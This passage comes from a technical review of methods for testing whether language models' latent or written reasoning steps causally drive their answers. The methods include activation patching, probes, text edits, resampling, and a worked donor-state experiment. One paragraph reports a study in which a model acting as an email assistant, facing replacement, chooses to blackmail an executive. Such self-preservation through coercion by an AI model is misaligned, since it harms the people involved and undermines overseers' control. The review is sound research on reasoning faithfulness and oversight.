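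Benchmark results reported by Arad and colleagues show how much the choice between patching and gradient estimates can matter in ordinary language models, though none of the benchmark's models reasons in latent states. They score a method by how well the links it ranks highest preserve the model's performance, and higher scores are better. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, patching the links one by one scored 2.30, the plain gradient estimate 1.20 and a version with integrated gradients 1.85. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the same methods scored 1.21, 0.26 and 1.63. The plain estimate was much worse than patching in both models, but integrated gradients beat patching in the Qwen model.

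In Coconut or CODI, the gradient for an early state normally includes its influence through later latent steps, so it estimates a total effect. If the code stops gradients from passing through the vectors fed back in, the gradient omits part of that effect but still includes influence through the cache.

Aswal and colleagues used gradients differently, to find the directions in a latent state to which the answer is most sensitive. They collected the gradients from many questions and kept the smallest set of directions that captured 95% of their total squared size. Then they deleted those directions from the latent states. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

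| Model on GSM8K | Accuracy, untouched | Sensitive directions deleted | Random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 35.7% | 9.2% | 34.6% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 41.8% | 35.7% | 41.6% |
| Coconut, Llama | 33.2% | 31.3% | 33.4% |
| CODI, Llama | 44.4% | 11.3% | 44.6% |

The random control makes this good evidence that two of these models depend heavily on a small part of each state for their answers. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, the deleted part averaged 127 of 768 directions. On ProsQA, deleting the sensitive directions had almost no effect on either GPT-2 model.

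Amplifying the directions was less informative. Multiplying the sensitive directions by 100 changed 34.4% of the GPT-2 Coconut model's answers on ProsQA, compared with 1.2% for random directions, but on GSM8K both kinds changed about 85% of its answers. In the GPT-2 CODI model, random directions changed 94.4% of answers and sensitive ones only 40.0%. An edit that strong probably breaks the arithmetic whichever directions it uses.

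The gradient edits by Chang and colleagues have a similar limitation. They changed 24.1% of answers, which shows that an early latent state can steer the model, but not that the model normally uses the direction of the edit. A direction chosen to raise the correct answer's probability should do so if the state has any influence at all.

### Probes, the logit lens and matched controls

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from an activation. Liang and Pan trained theirs to predict one of 50 possible values from a vector of 256 numbers. They could read the intermediate result at all six latent positions, with probe confidence close to 1, even though swapping the fifth or sixth position almost never transferred the donor's answer. The logit lens, which Shen and colleagues used on CODI, needs no training because it decodes an activation with the model's own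 output matrix.

Chang and colleagues trained a linear map from latent states to the hidden states of written reasoning steps. The map raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61 over using no map, and they concluded that latent states are faithful, compressed versions of the written steps. But using no map is an easy baseline to beat. Hidden states often share a large common component, so a map that returned the average hidden state of the written steps for every question might also score well. A better control would have been to compare the real pairs with pairs from mismatched questions.

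Aswal and colleagues tested whether decodable results depend on latent reasoning. They applied the logit lens to models without the relevant training or recurrence and counted how often the top tokens included an intermediate result from the reference solution. The table gives the average over all positions on GSM8K.

| Model | Built on GPT-2 | Built on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| CODI | 41.5% | 30.2% |
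| Coconut | 45.4% | 72.5% |
| Pause tokens, no recurrence | 62.1% | 58.2% |
| Trained only on written reasoning | 28.2% | 27.4% |
| Base model, no training on the task | 0.4% | 30.7% |

The pause-token models, which feed no state back, had higher rates than CODI, and the Llama base model matched CODI without any latent training. The averages put the GPT-2 CODI model at a slight disadvantage because its rate alternated between 70–75% at four positions and about 0.5% at the other three, while the pause-token model's rate was 59–66% at every position. Still, given these controls, a decoded intermediate result cannot be treated as a sign of recurrent reasoning.

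The same problem affects a claim about ProsQA. Hao and colleagues saw the probability of the correct branch of the graph rise over Coconut's latent steps and took this as a sign that the model was searching several branches at once. The pause-token model produced the same pattern. After four steps, its top-ranked candidate was correct 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% for Coconut. These controls show that the pattern can arise without recurrence, though they don't rule out search in Coconut.

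Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, looked for complete solutions instead of single numbers. They took the ten most probable tokens at each latent position and worked backwards from the answer, checking that the numbers needed for each step appeared before its result. They found a complete reference solution in 65–93% of correctly answered GSM8K problems, depending on the model. Because using ten tokens per position could produce matches by chance, they also searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. This control doesn't show that recurrence produced the solution.

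They also developed a check that doesn't need a reference solution. It changes the question and tests whether the decoded values change as a proposed solution predicts. Because the check intervenes on the question instead of the latent state, it can show that the question determines a decoded value, but an overwrite is still needed to show that the value affects the answer.

### The methods side by side

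The table treats each method as a test of a single question. "Site" means one layer at one position.

| Method | Question it answers | Resolution | Number of runs | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite and recompute | Does the answer depend on the vector this step passes on? | One latent state | 1 baseline, then 1 per state | Unfamiliar values, or routes around the state |
| Activation patching | Which sites carry the difference between two questions? | One site | 2, then 1 per site | Copies at other sites |
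| Path patching | Does the effect travel by this route? | One link or route | 1 baseline, then 2 per route | Combinations of states that no normal run contains |
| Attribution patching | Roughly what would each patch do? | All sites at once | 2 forward, 1 backward | Effects that don't follow a straight line |
| Deleting sensitive directions | Does the answer need these directions? | Part of a latent state | 1 forward and 1 backward to find them, then 1 per edit | Unfamiliar states |
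| Linear probe | Can a classifier read this quantity here? | One site | 1, plus training on many questions | Information the model doesn't use |
| Logit lens | Does the output matrix turn this activation into the expected token? | One site | 1 | Patterns that arise without latent reasoning |

Liang and Pan's design has 48 sites for a list of three numbers, so a full set of patches takes 50 runs per corrupted question. Overwriting each of the six latent states once takes seven runs. For a larger model, it makes sense to use gradients to find promising sites, then confirm the best ones with real patches.

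### Where the results agree and where they conflict

The results agree most closely on ProsQA. Restoring the latent positions recovered little, deleting sensitive directions did almost nothing, and removing the latent phase barely affected most models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that Coconut and CODI rarely needed any latent steps to reach their final answers on ProsQA or PrOntoQA, a similar logic task. When they trained models to answer with or without latent steps, Coconut did equally well both ways on these tasks, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 points. The models' ProsQA answers therefore depend mostly on the question. On GSM8K, every kind of intervention showed a strong dependence on latent states in at least one Coconut or CODI model.

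In Liang and Pan's model, a probe can find the intermediate result in the fifth latent position, but swapping that position has little effect on the answer. These findings are compatible because the probe only tests whether the result is present there, and the answer doesn't depend on that copy alone.

Cywinski and colleagues could decode intermediate results just as clearly when the model's answer was wrong, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe found complete solutions less often in those cases. The findings may differ because a model can compute both intermediate results correctly and still make a mistake in the last step. The studies also used different problems, and those in Cywinski and colleagues' study came from 20 templates with a fixed number of steps.

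Other conflicts reflect differences between models. On GSM8K, deleting sensitive directions severely damaged Coconut's performance with GPT-2 but barely affected it with Llama, while CODI showed the opposite pattern. Because the procedure was the same, these results don't show that either training method generally makes a model depend more on these directions. Removing the latent phase from the Llama Coconut model lowered its accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%, but restoring all its latent positions in a corrupted run recovered only about 20% of the divergence. The latent phase may be necessary but not sufficient, or removing it may have lowered accuracy by putting the model into an unfamiliar format.

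The largest disagreement is over the effect of replacing every latent state with states from another question. This changed nearly all the answers in Jin and colleagues' GPT-2 Coconut model on GSM8K, but very few in Chang and colleagues' experiment. Both groups tested nearly the same thing, so the difference probably lies in the models or in how they carried out the swap. Larger models may be better at working out the answer from the question alone. Running one swap procedure on both sets of models, using the same problems and treating the later states the same way, would show whether that is the reason.

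## The same question asked of written reasoning

Researchers can run the same kind of test on written reasoning by changing one step, letting the model regenerate everything after it, and checking whether the answer changes to match. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) traces the design to Lanham and colleagues, who inserted mistakes into chains of thought in 2023. Later studies applied it to many more models, and some of the problems researchers encountered also affect tests on latent states.

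### Change a step, cut the text, let the model continue

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. On GSM8K, the altered step led the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases. On a harder arithmetic task, the same kind of change led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases.

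Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning is "decorative" on easy tasks and constrains the answer on hard ones. The contrast is good evidence that this model follows its text more closely when a task is hard for it. But "decorative" is too strong, because a model can rely on its own reasoning and still reject a number that contradicts the question. Their classification doesn't reliably separate these cases. They had another language model judge whether each successful continuation had silently ignored the change or openly corrected it, and the share judged silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the wording of the judge's instructions.

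Early changes led to wrong answers in 33.5% of cases, and late changes in 22.5%. The rate was 41.0% with nine or more steps left and 19.7% with one or two left. If later steps mainly repaired the damage, we would expect the rate to fall with more steps left, although problems with longer solutions are probably also harder.

### A readable step has a known implication

An experimenter can write any value into a text and, on a suitable task, work out exactly what should follow. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into the answer. In one, the model marks each item of a grading rubric true or false, then adds up the points. Suppose three items are worth 2, 3 and 3 points and the model marks only the first two true. The score is 5, and changing the third item to true should make it 8.

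On the grading task, the answers of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with its own rubric in 83% of cases before any edit, and both before and after the edit in 70%. On a task that asked for the output of a short program, the same two figures were 74% and 16%. Agreement between the written steps and the answer was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer depended on those steps. Somov and colleagues suggest that a strong model can work out the output directly from the program, whereas it needs the rubric to determine the grade.

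Across the 12 models tested, some failures came from errors in applying the rule rather than from ignoring the edit. The gap largely disappeared when an external tool computed the answer from the models' steps.

### The model may correct the edit

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of edit to the reasoning of nine open models. Some inserted a false fact or an unrelated paragraph, while others kept the content correct. The models usually still reached the right answer, though the test included only problems that all nine could solve. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found much weaker recovery in four ordinary instruction-following models, which solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was.

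The models that von Recum and colleagues tested expressed doubt more often after most edits, for example by writing "wait". Even a correct step written by another model could trigger this. Paraphrasing the reasoning instead lowered the share of sentences expressing doubt, from 15.3% in unedited reasoning to 7.6%, and reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit. Because a change of wording alone can alter the answer, a test that changes a step's content also needs a control that only rephrases the step.

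Asking the model whether it noticed the edit does not solve the problem. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that four large reasoning models detected changes no better than chance unless warned that there might be some, and only modestly better after a warning. But a model can undo an edit without reporting it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang and Mahajan, 2026), models given inserted text that contradicted their usual preferences often returned to those preferences without mentioning that the text was not theirs.

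Sampled text can also diverge by chance, and replaying the random draws helps less once the two texts differ in length. Researchers usually deal with this by comparing rates over many runs. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), for example, used 100 generations per question in each condition.

### Text editing and activation patching on the same problems

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text editing with activation patching directly. Their problems ask a model to follow a chain of made-up facts, as in this simplified example:

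- The guide of Dorin is Pelu.
- The rival of Pelu is Samo.
- The rival of Tavik is Benu.

When asked for the rival of Dorin's guide, the model should write Pelu as step one and Samo as step two, then answer Samo. If step one were Tavik instead, the answer should be Benu.

For the text edit, they replaced Pelu with Tavik in the model's writing, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. For the patch, they changed the fact about Dorin in the prompt, ran the model again and stored its activations where it wrote Tavik. They then inserted those activations into the original run at the word Pelu, in one layer only, leaving the written word unchanged. In both tests, a step counted as "load-bearing" only if the answer changed to the predicted one, here Benu.

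The experiment used 50 generated problems at each length from two to six lookups, with greedy decoding throughout. Keeping only runs with a correct answer in the required format left 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Intervention | Predicted answer, Qwen3-4B | Predicted answer, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Text edit at the step | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Patch at the step | 76.9% | 54.8% |
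| Same patch at a random position | 11.3% | – |
| Patch at the fact in the prompt | 83% | – |

The patching figures for steps come from layer 8 of 36 in the larger model and the best middle layer in the smaller one. The random-position control shows that the effect depends on where the activations go. Patching after the model had answered never produced the predicted answer.

On matched cases in the larger model, text editing scored 11.4 points higher than patching. Only the text edit produced the predicted answer in 111 cases, and only the patch did in 14. The gap was 20.2 points on problems with two lookups and 6.6 points on problems with six.

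The larger model's patching rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every length, while the smaller model's fell from 68.4% at two lookups to 29.7% at six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this to mean that the smaller model's stated steps become mere narration as problems get longer. But part of the drop may reflect the smaller model's ability, because it has to complete the remaining lookups correctly from the new word to produce the predicted answer, and it managed a usable run on fewer than half of the original problems. The figure for six lookups may also rest on few problems, because the 120 runs cover five lengths.

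### Does text editing overstate, or does patching understate?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the written steps, and recommend treating its scores as upper bounds. One of their concerns is that the model may reread the altered text, but that is how written reasoning normally affects later steps. If changing Pelu to Tavik changes the answer to Benu, the model has used the written word. Neither the edit nor the patch shows that the model needed the word in the original run, since it might have reached Samo another way.

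There are better reasons to think that patching understates the dependence. A patch at the output of layer 8 doesn't change the keys and values in the layers up to that point, so later positions can still read Pelu there. If the names differ in length, the patch also replaced only part of the longer one. Patching the fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer in only 83% of cases, although the correct answer depends on that fact by construction, so the method seems to miss some real dependence. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane put the result for written steps at about 96% of this ceiling, but 76.9 divided by 83 is 93%.

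The last step of each problem may explain why the gap shrinks with length. The answer only repeats the last step, and copying a word may rely more on the early layers, which the patch does not change. If the two tests differed by 40 points on last steps and agreed on all others, the gap would be 20 points with two steps and about 7 with six, close to the reported 20.2 and 6.6. This is a guess based on two figures, but a breakdown by step would test it.

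The gap therefore doesn't establish that text editing overstates the effect, and at least part of it probably comes from patching too little. Patching several layers together, starting from the lowest, would help settle this. If the score rose towards 88%, the original patch left too much of the old word in place.

### Patching the whole chain of thought

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, asked whether the answer depends on the reasoning as a whole. They prepared one prompt with reasoning and one without, both ending in a reference answer. At one layer at a time, they copied activations from the prompt without reasoning into the reasoning positions of the other, and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. As a placebo, they patched an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning and averaged the result over several draws. Their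 score for each layer is

$$\mathrm{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_{\text{reasoning}} - \Delta_{\text{placebo}})}{\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} + \Delta_{\text{placebo}}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is a fall in log-probability, counted as zero if the probability rises. They also set the score to zero when both falls are tiny. Falls of 0.3 and 0.1 give a score of 0.5, but so do 0.03 and 0.01, so the score doesn't measure the size of the effect.

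Among 11 models tested on 20 StrategyQA questions, Phi-mini-MoE had the highest score averaged over all layers, at 0.123. Phi-4-mini-reasoning averaged 0.082, the much larger Phi-4 only 0.0065, and Qwen3-4B 0.0000. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues say scores near zero may mean that the model bypasses the reasoning. But when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched single steps in Qwen3-4B, the model gave the predicted answer 76.9% of the time.

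The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the tasks differ and the reasoning on StrategyQA came from the dataset, not from the model. Averaging over layers also dilutes an effect confined to a few of them. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero at one layer may only mean that the model had already processed the reasoning in earlier layers. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a different intervention, deleting internal features active both with and without written reasoning, and also found that the effect varied greatly between layers.

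The patches are a more serious problem. Both prompts begin with the same question, so the activations there are identical and a placebo patch at those positions changes nothing. The method also matches positions by number. The shorter prompt contains the answer near the point where the longer one begins its reasoning, so the patch may insert activations that already encode the answer, which could hide a real dependence on the reasoning. The near-zero scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, are also uninformative, because those prompts contained the phrase "Let's think step by step" but no reasoning.

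Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, patched the activations of one whole equation across four layers in models solving short arithmetic problems. The answer depended strongly on the written reasoning and little on the question. It depended most on the latest equations, partly because Kudo and colleagues kept the later text fixed. If the later text still contains B = 5, changing the activations of an earlier equation can't change that 5.

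### Resampling a sentence many times

An edit shows what happens when a particular wrong sentence replaces the original. It doesn't show what the model would have written if it hadn't produced that sentence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, addressed this by returning to the start of each sentence and having the model continue 100 times. They compared the answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence:

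$$\text{importance}(S_i) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\big)$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ is its resampled replacement, and $A$ and $A'$ are the answers with and without the original. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only replacements with a different meaning, because rewording the sentence would show little about its importance.

They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. Sentences that contained a plan or expressed uncertainty had more influence than those that contained calculations. When they instead interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, the calculations seemed most important.

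One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model's reasoning initially leads towards 20, since each of the five digits converts to four binary digits. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the correct answer is 19. In the thirteenth sentence, the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance that it will eventually answer correctly rises sharply. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't reveal this increase, because the model has chosen a successful method but hasn't yet carried it out.

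Resampling can also give a low score to a necessary calculation. If the model writes $3 \times 4 = 12$, changing the 12 to 15 may ruin the answer. But leaving the calculation out changes little if the model would then do it a sentence later. An edit tests whether later text uses the 12, while resampling tests whether the answer depended on the model writing it at that point.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled repeatedly until the removed content stopped coming back. They studied a scenario in which a model acting as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to replace it and finds compromising information about that executive. Sentences about self-preservation usually disappeared within a few rounds, and removing them barely affected whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more influence.

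They also compared ways of inserting sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the final decision, while sentences the model had generated at that point sometimes eliminated the blackmail. This is evidence that artificial edits can make a step seem less influential than it is, although the model's sentences may also have differed from the handwritten ones in content beyond the intended doubt.

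The method takes a lot of compute. Solutions in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each sentence requires about 14,400 continuations for an average solution.

### Which lessons apply to latent steps

Text edits have the same cache problem as latent overwrites. If an experimenter changes "= 13" to "= 15", the cache still holds the keys and values the model computed at the equals sign while producing 13, and the model can use them when it generates later text.

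Jia and Mu's results also suggest grouping questions by how reliably the model solves them. If latent reasoning behaves similarly, a low flip rate on easy questions could hide a strong dependence on hard ones. Li and colleagues' early stopping resembles forcing a written answer, so it could miss a latent step that sets up a later calculation but doesn't yet make the answer available.

Artificial replacements do not bias the test in the same direction for written and latent reasoning. Handwritten sentences had too little effect in the blackmail scenario, whereas zeros changed far more ProsQA answers than averages or noise did in Jin and colleagues' Llama-based CODI model. Researchers therefore can't use a result from written reasoning to correct a latent model's flip rate.

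Resampling can't be applied directly to Coconut or CODI, because their latent states are normally deterministic and there are no alternatives to sample. A donor state from another question is the nearest substitute, but unlike a resampled sentence, it was produced in a different context. A model that adds noise to its latent states during normal use would allow a closer equivalent.

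## A worked test: does one step hold an intermediate result?

Suppose a CODI model with six latent steps answers this problem: "Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5 pens. How many are left?" The third latent state decodes to 12, so a researcher suspects that this step holds the intermediate product. To test whether the model uses the 12, the researcher can overwrite the state with one from another problem, chosen so that the model should give one answer if it uses the value in that state and a different answer if it doesn't.

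### The donor and the possible answers

The base problem has a product of 12 and an answer of 7. In the donor problem, Ana has 3 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 2, so the product is 18 and the answer is 16. The experimenter records the donor's third state, replaces the third state of the base run with it, and lets the model recompute states four to six. The base question stays in place, so later steps can still use the fact that Ana gives away 5.

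| New answer | Calculation | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 18 − 5 | The state carried the donor's product, and later steps used it |
| 16 | 18 − 2 | The state carried the donor's finished answer |
| 7 | 12 − 5 | The model ignored the overwrite |
| 10 | 12 − 2 | The state carried the number of pens given away |
| Anything else | – | The overwrite probably damaged the computation |

If the model answers 7, it may still use step 3, because a backup elsewhere could preserve that answer. An answer of 13 is more informative because it isn't the answer to either problem, so the model must have combined something from each.

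The copied state might not hold the product. Both problems have 3 boxes, so a state that carried only the donor's 6 would also lead to $3 \times 6 - 5 = 13$. This is a realistic worry because when Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, changed single words and digits in questions given to four language models, some ordinary and some looped, every change left a detectable trace at the end of the prompt.

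A better donor has 2 boxes of 9 pens, with 2 given away. Its product and answer are still 18 and 16, but if the step carried only the 9, the result would now be $3 \times 9 - 5 = 22$, and if it carried only the 2, the result would be $2 \times 4 - 5 = 3$. Only the product, or both factors together, would give 13. The main test should use donors like this one, which differ from the base problem in all three numbers.

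### Why the donor needs a different last operation

If the donor also gave away 5 pens, its own answer would be $18 - 5 = 13$. A carried product and a carried finished answer would then produce the same output, as they did in the swap in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*.

Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, tested several kinds of donor on one GPT-2 CODI model. In their example, Alice has 7 red balls and 8 blue ones and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13 balls. In the main donor, she has 11 red balls left and 8 blue ones, so the answer is 19. They copied the donor's current hidden state, and its cached values from the last four layers at the latent positions, into the original run. The table shows how often the model then preferred 19, or the equivalent answer in other problems.

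| Donor | Donor's own answer | Model preferred 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 red balls left, 8 blue | 19 | 99–100% |
| Other numbers with the same total | 19 | 40–45% |
| 11 red balls left, different number of blue | Not 19 | 10–18% |

The main donor's success is equally consistent with the step carrying 11 or 19. The donors in the last row distinguish between these possibilities, and their results show no sign that the step carried 11. The model was choosing among only four or five candidate answers, so guessing would have produced 19 in 20–25% of cases. Ding and colleagues conclude that the cache has no reusable slot for the intermediate result. But these figures come from the last latent step, when the model may already have added the red and blue balls, so an earlier step could still hold 11 by itself.

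Another result is harder to explain. Some donors had 11 red balls left and 8 blue ones but started from different numbers, for example 14 minus 3 instead of 13 minus 2. They led to 19 in only 31–37% of cases, although their own answer was also 19. If the paper describes these donors correctly, the cached values depend on both the numbers in the question and the results computed from them.

Merin solved the donor problem differently, in tests on Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model that answered two-step arithmetic problems directly. The paired problems had the same answer but different intermediate results and different last numbers. Merin replaced one problem's hidden states with its partner's, in every layer, at the five positions between the equation for the intermediate result and the position that produces the answer. If those states carried the intermediate result, the model would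 give an answer that belonged to neither problem. It did so in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs. When the paired problems instead had the same last number, the model gave the partner's answer in about 8% of pairs, but this could be because the states carried the answer itself.

If both problems have the same answer, the test can't show whether the overwritten step carries the donor's answer, because carrying it over would leave the output unchanged. The pens donor avoids this problem because 7, 13 and 16 are all different.

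### The controls

Each control repeats the test with one change.

| Control | What the experimenter does | Result if step 3 holds the product |
|---|---|---|
| Same-problem donor | Takes the third state from a reworded version of the base problem | 7 |
| Random step | Replaces the state at another step with the donor's state from that step | 13 less often than at step 3 |
| Length-matched noise | Writes a random vector as long as the donor's state | 13 very rarely |
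| Cache replaced | Also copies the donor's keys and values from the earlier latent positions | 13 at least as often |
| Donor's numbers in the question | Copies the donor's activations for the boxes and pens per box into the base question | 13 |

The same-problem donor measures how much damage comes from moving a state between runs, even when its numbers are right. Overwriting a random step tests whether the effect is specific to step 3. If overwriting other steps produces 13 just as often, step 3 may still hold the product, but it isn't the only step that does.

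The last control checks that the test can produce 13 at all. Without it, a failure to find a carried product would be hard to interpret. In Merin's experiment, a similar replacement at one of the numbers in the question produced the predicted answer in 88–90% of pairs, so the low rate of 0.2–0.3% for replacements further on wasn't due to an insensitive test.

The overwrite leaves the base run's earlier keys and values in the cache, so later steps may still read 12 from them. The experimenter should replace the vector alone, then the earlier latent keys and values alone, and then both. If 13 appears only when the cache changes, the product reaches later steps through the cache, and the claim about the third state is wrong as stated. The question's keys and values have to stay, because replacing them too would bring in the donor's 2 and could produce 16 whatever step 3 holds.

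Ding and colleagues made this comparison with their main donor. At the fifth latent step, replacing the hidden state alone transferred the donor's answer in 24.6% of cases, and replacing the latent cache alone did so in 70.4%. At the sixth, the figures were 0% and 100%, though the 0% may only reflect the fact that CODI doesn't use its last vector. The fifth-step figures are more useful and suggest that replacing only the vector can miss much of what a step passes on.

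### How many pairs, and what to fix in advance

To estimate a rate to within $\varepsilon$, with probability $\delta$ of a larger error, Asiaee gives a sufficient number of independent pairs:

$$n \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence, the formula gives $\log(40)/(2 \times 0.05^2)$, or 738 pairs. It is cautious because it works for any rate. With the 240 pairs that Ding and colleagues used for their ball problems, the margin would be about nine points, still enough to separate 99% from 18%. Reusing a few questions in many pairs would make the true margin wider.

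The test should include only pairs in which the model answers both problems correctly without intervention. If the model solves 60% of such problems, and success on one is independent of success on the other, only 36% of pairs qualify. The experimenter would need to generate about 2,050 pairs to keep 738. This filter also limits the claim to problems the model can solve.

Before looking at the results, the experimenter should write down:

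- the model checkpoint, and how the latent steps are numbered
- the rule for generating pairs, including the requirement that all the predicted answers differ
- how to extract the answer from the model's output
- the number of pairs, and which ones to exclude
- the thresholds for success and failure

The result is an average over the numbers and donors used, so changing the range of numbers or the way of choosing donors changes the claim. If step 3 was chosen because it did best of six steps in a pilot, the main test needs new pairs.

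The thresholds should leave room for an unclear result. When Merin edited part of a state, the model was judged to use that part only if the predicted answer appeared at least ten points more often than after a random edit, with a confidence interval above zero. It was judged not to use that part only if the interval's upper end was below two points, and any other result was unclear. Without this middle category, an experimenter could present a four-point difference as either a small success or a failure.

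### Two contrasting results

The figures in the next two tables are invented for illustration. Each table assumes 750 pairs. The column headings show predictions for the pens problem, which stand for the corresponding predictions in every pair.

**Illustrative result A**

| Condition | 13 | 16 | 7 | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor state at step 3 | 62% | 4% | 25% | 9% |
| Same-problem donor | 1% | 0% | 95% | 4% |
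| Random other step | 11% | 6% | 74% | 9% |
| Length-matched noise | 1% | 1% | 61% | 37% |
| Donor state and cache | 74% | 5% | 13% | 8% |

**Illustrative result B**

| Condition | 13 | 16 | 7 | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor state at step 3 | 6% | 41% | 30% | 23% |
| Same-problem donor | 1% | 0% | 79% | 20% |
| Random other step | 5% | 38% | 35% | 22% |
| Length-matched noise | 1% | 1% | 55% | 43% |
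| Donor state and cache | 7% | 63% | 12% | 18% |

Result A supports the claim. The donor's state usually leads to 13, noise almost never does, and step 3 has a much larger effect than other steps. Replacing the cache as well lowers the share of unchanged answers from 25% to 13%, so the model was probably still reading the original product from the cache in some pairs.

In result B, the state mostly holds the finished answer, as do states at other steps. The model seems to have completed the subtraction by step 3, although an earlier step might hold the product. Even the same-problem donor changes 21% of answers, so much of the "other" column probably comes from moving a state between runs.

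The flip rates are nearly the same, at 75% in A and 70% in B. Using donors with the same last operation wouldn't have done much to distinguish A from B either. The first two columns would have merged, and 66% of answers in A and 47% in B would have matched the donor's, so the step could have appeared to carry the product in both cases.

### Editing one variable inside a state

A donor state replaces the whole hidden state. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) changed only the part that seemed to hold one variable, which they call a register. They then checked whether the model computed its next step from the new value.

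The task is a walk among eight states. In one version, the states are $1$, $i$, $j$, $k$ and their negatives, from a number system called the quaternions. Each move multiplies the current state by another quaternion. The order of the moves affects only the sign of the result, since $ij = k$ but $ji = -k$. A second version, based on the dihedral group, has a different rule for the sign. The model reads a list of moves and writes the state after each one, with a separate token for the sign.

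Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on this task. At the token for the current sign, they changed the hidden state $z$ entering a middle layer:

$$\tilde{z} = z + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $\tilde{s}$ is the same state with the opposite sign, and $\mu$ is the average hidden state for each. The projection $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of the difference in 16 chosen directions out of 3,584. The edit doesn't change the written token. If the current state is $i$ and the next move multiplies it by $j$, the model should normally write $ji = -k$. After an edit to $-i$, it should write $j(-i) = k$.

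| Test | Quaternions | Dihedral group |
|---|---|---|
| Next sign follows the edited state | 80% | 91% |
| Same test, edit in random or perpendicular directions | About 2% | About 2% |
| Next sign follows the current move, not the source run's next sign | 79.8% | 90.3% |
| Next sign follows the edit when the model writes its own earlier steps | 66.0% | 90.2% |

The third test resembles the choice between 13 and 16. Shih and colleagues took the new value from a run whose next sign conflicted with the sign the current move required. The model usually applied the current move instead of copying the other run's next sign. They also compared different next moves from the same edited state. The model favoured the sign for the actual move over the sign for the alternative by 57 and 68 points.

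The main result held in Mistral-7B, at 93% and 94%. Models without training on the written steps stayed near 50%. In the last test, the quaternion result missed the 70% threshold that Shih and colleagues set in advance. That test also covers only runs where the model wrote every earlier step correctly, which were 46% of quaternion runs and 77% of dihedral runs.

These results are good evidence that the edit changes a computation and doesn't simply insert a finished output, but another explanation also fits them. In both versions, reversing the sign before any move also reverses it afterwards. The model could apply the move to the edited state, or it could apply the move to the original state, which the written token still shows, and then reverse the result because of the edit. For $i$ followed by $j$, both routes give $k$.

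Editing the letter would help separate these explanations, because the edit's effect on the next sign depends on the next move. Changing $i$ to $j$ leaves the sign unchanged if the next move is $j$ ($ji = -k$, $jj = -1$) but reverses it if the next move is $i$ ($ii = -1$, $ij = k$).

The models in this experiment wrote down every state, so the experiment doesn't show that a latent step works the same way. Merin made a similar edit to a value that Qwen2.5-7B never writes. The prompts asked for the capital of the country that a given city is in. At the city's name, Merin replaced only the directions that carried the country with another country's, and the model gave that other country's capital in 79% of pairs. The same edit at the end of the prompt changed no answers, even though a simple classifier could identify the country there at least 92% of the time in the later layers.

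### Several mechanisms can produce 13

Even if every pair gave 13 and every control behaved as expected, the third state might not hold the product. The table shows three possible mechanisms, using the donor with 2 boxes of 9 pens.

| What the third state holds | What later steps do | Base run | With the donor's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | Subtract the 5 in the question | $12 - 5 = 7$ | $18 - 5 = 13$ |
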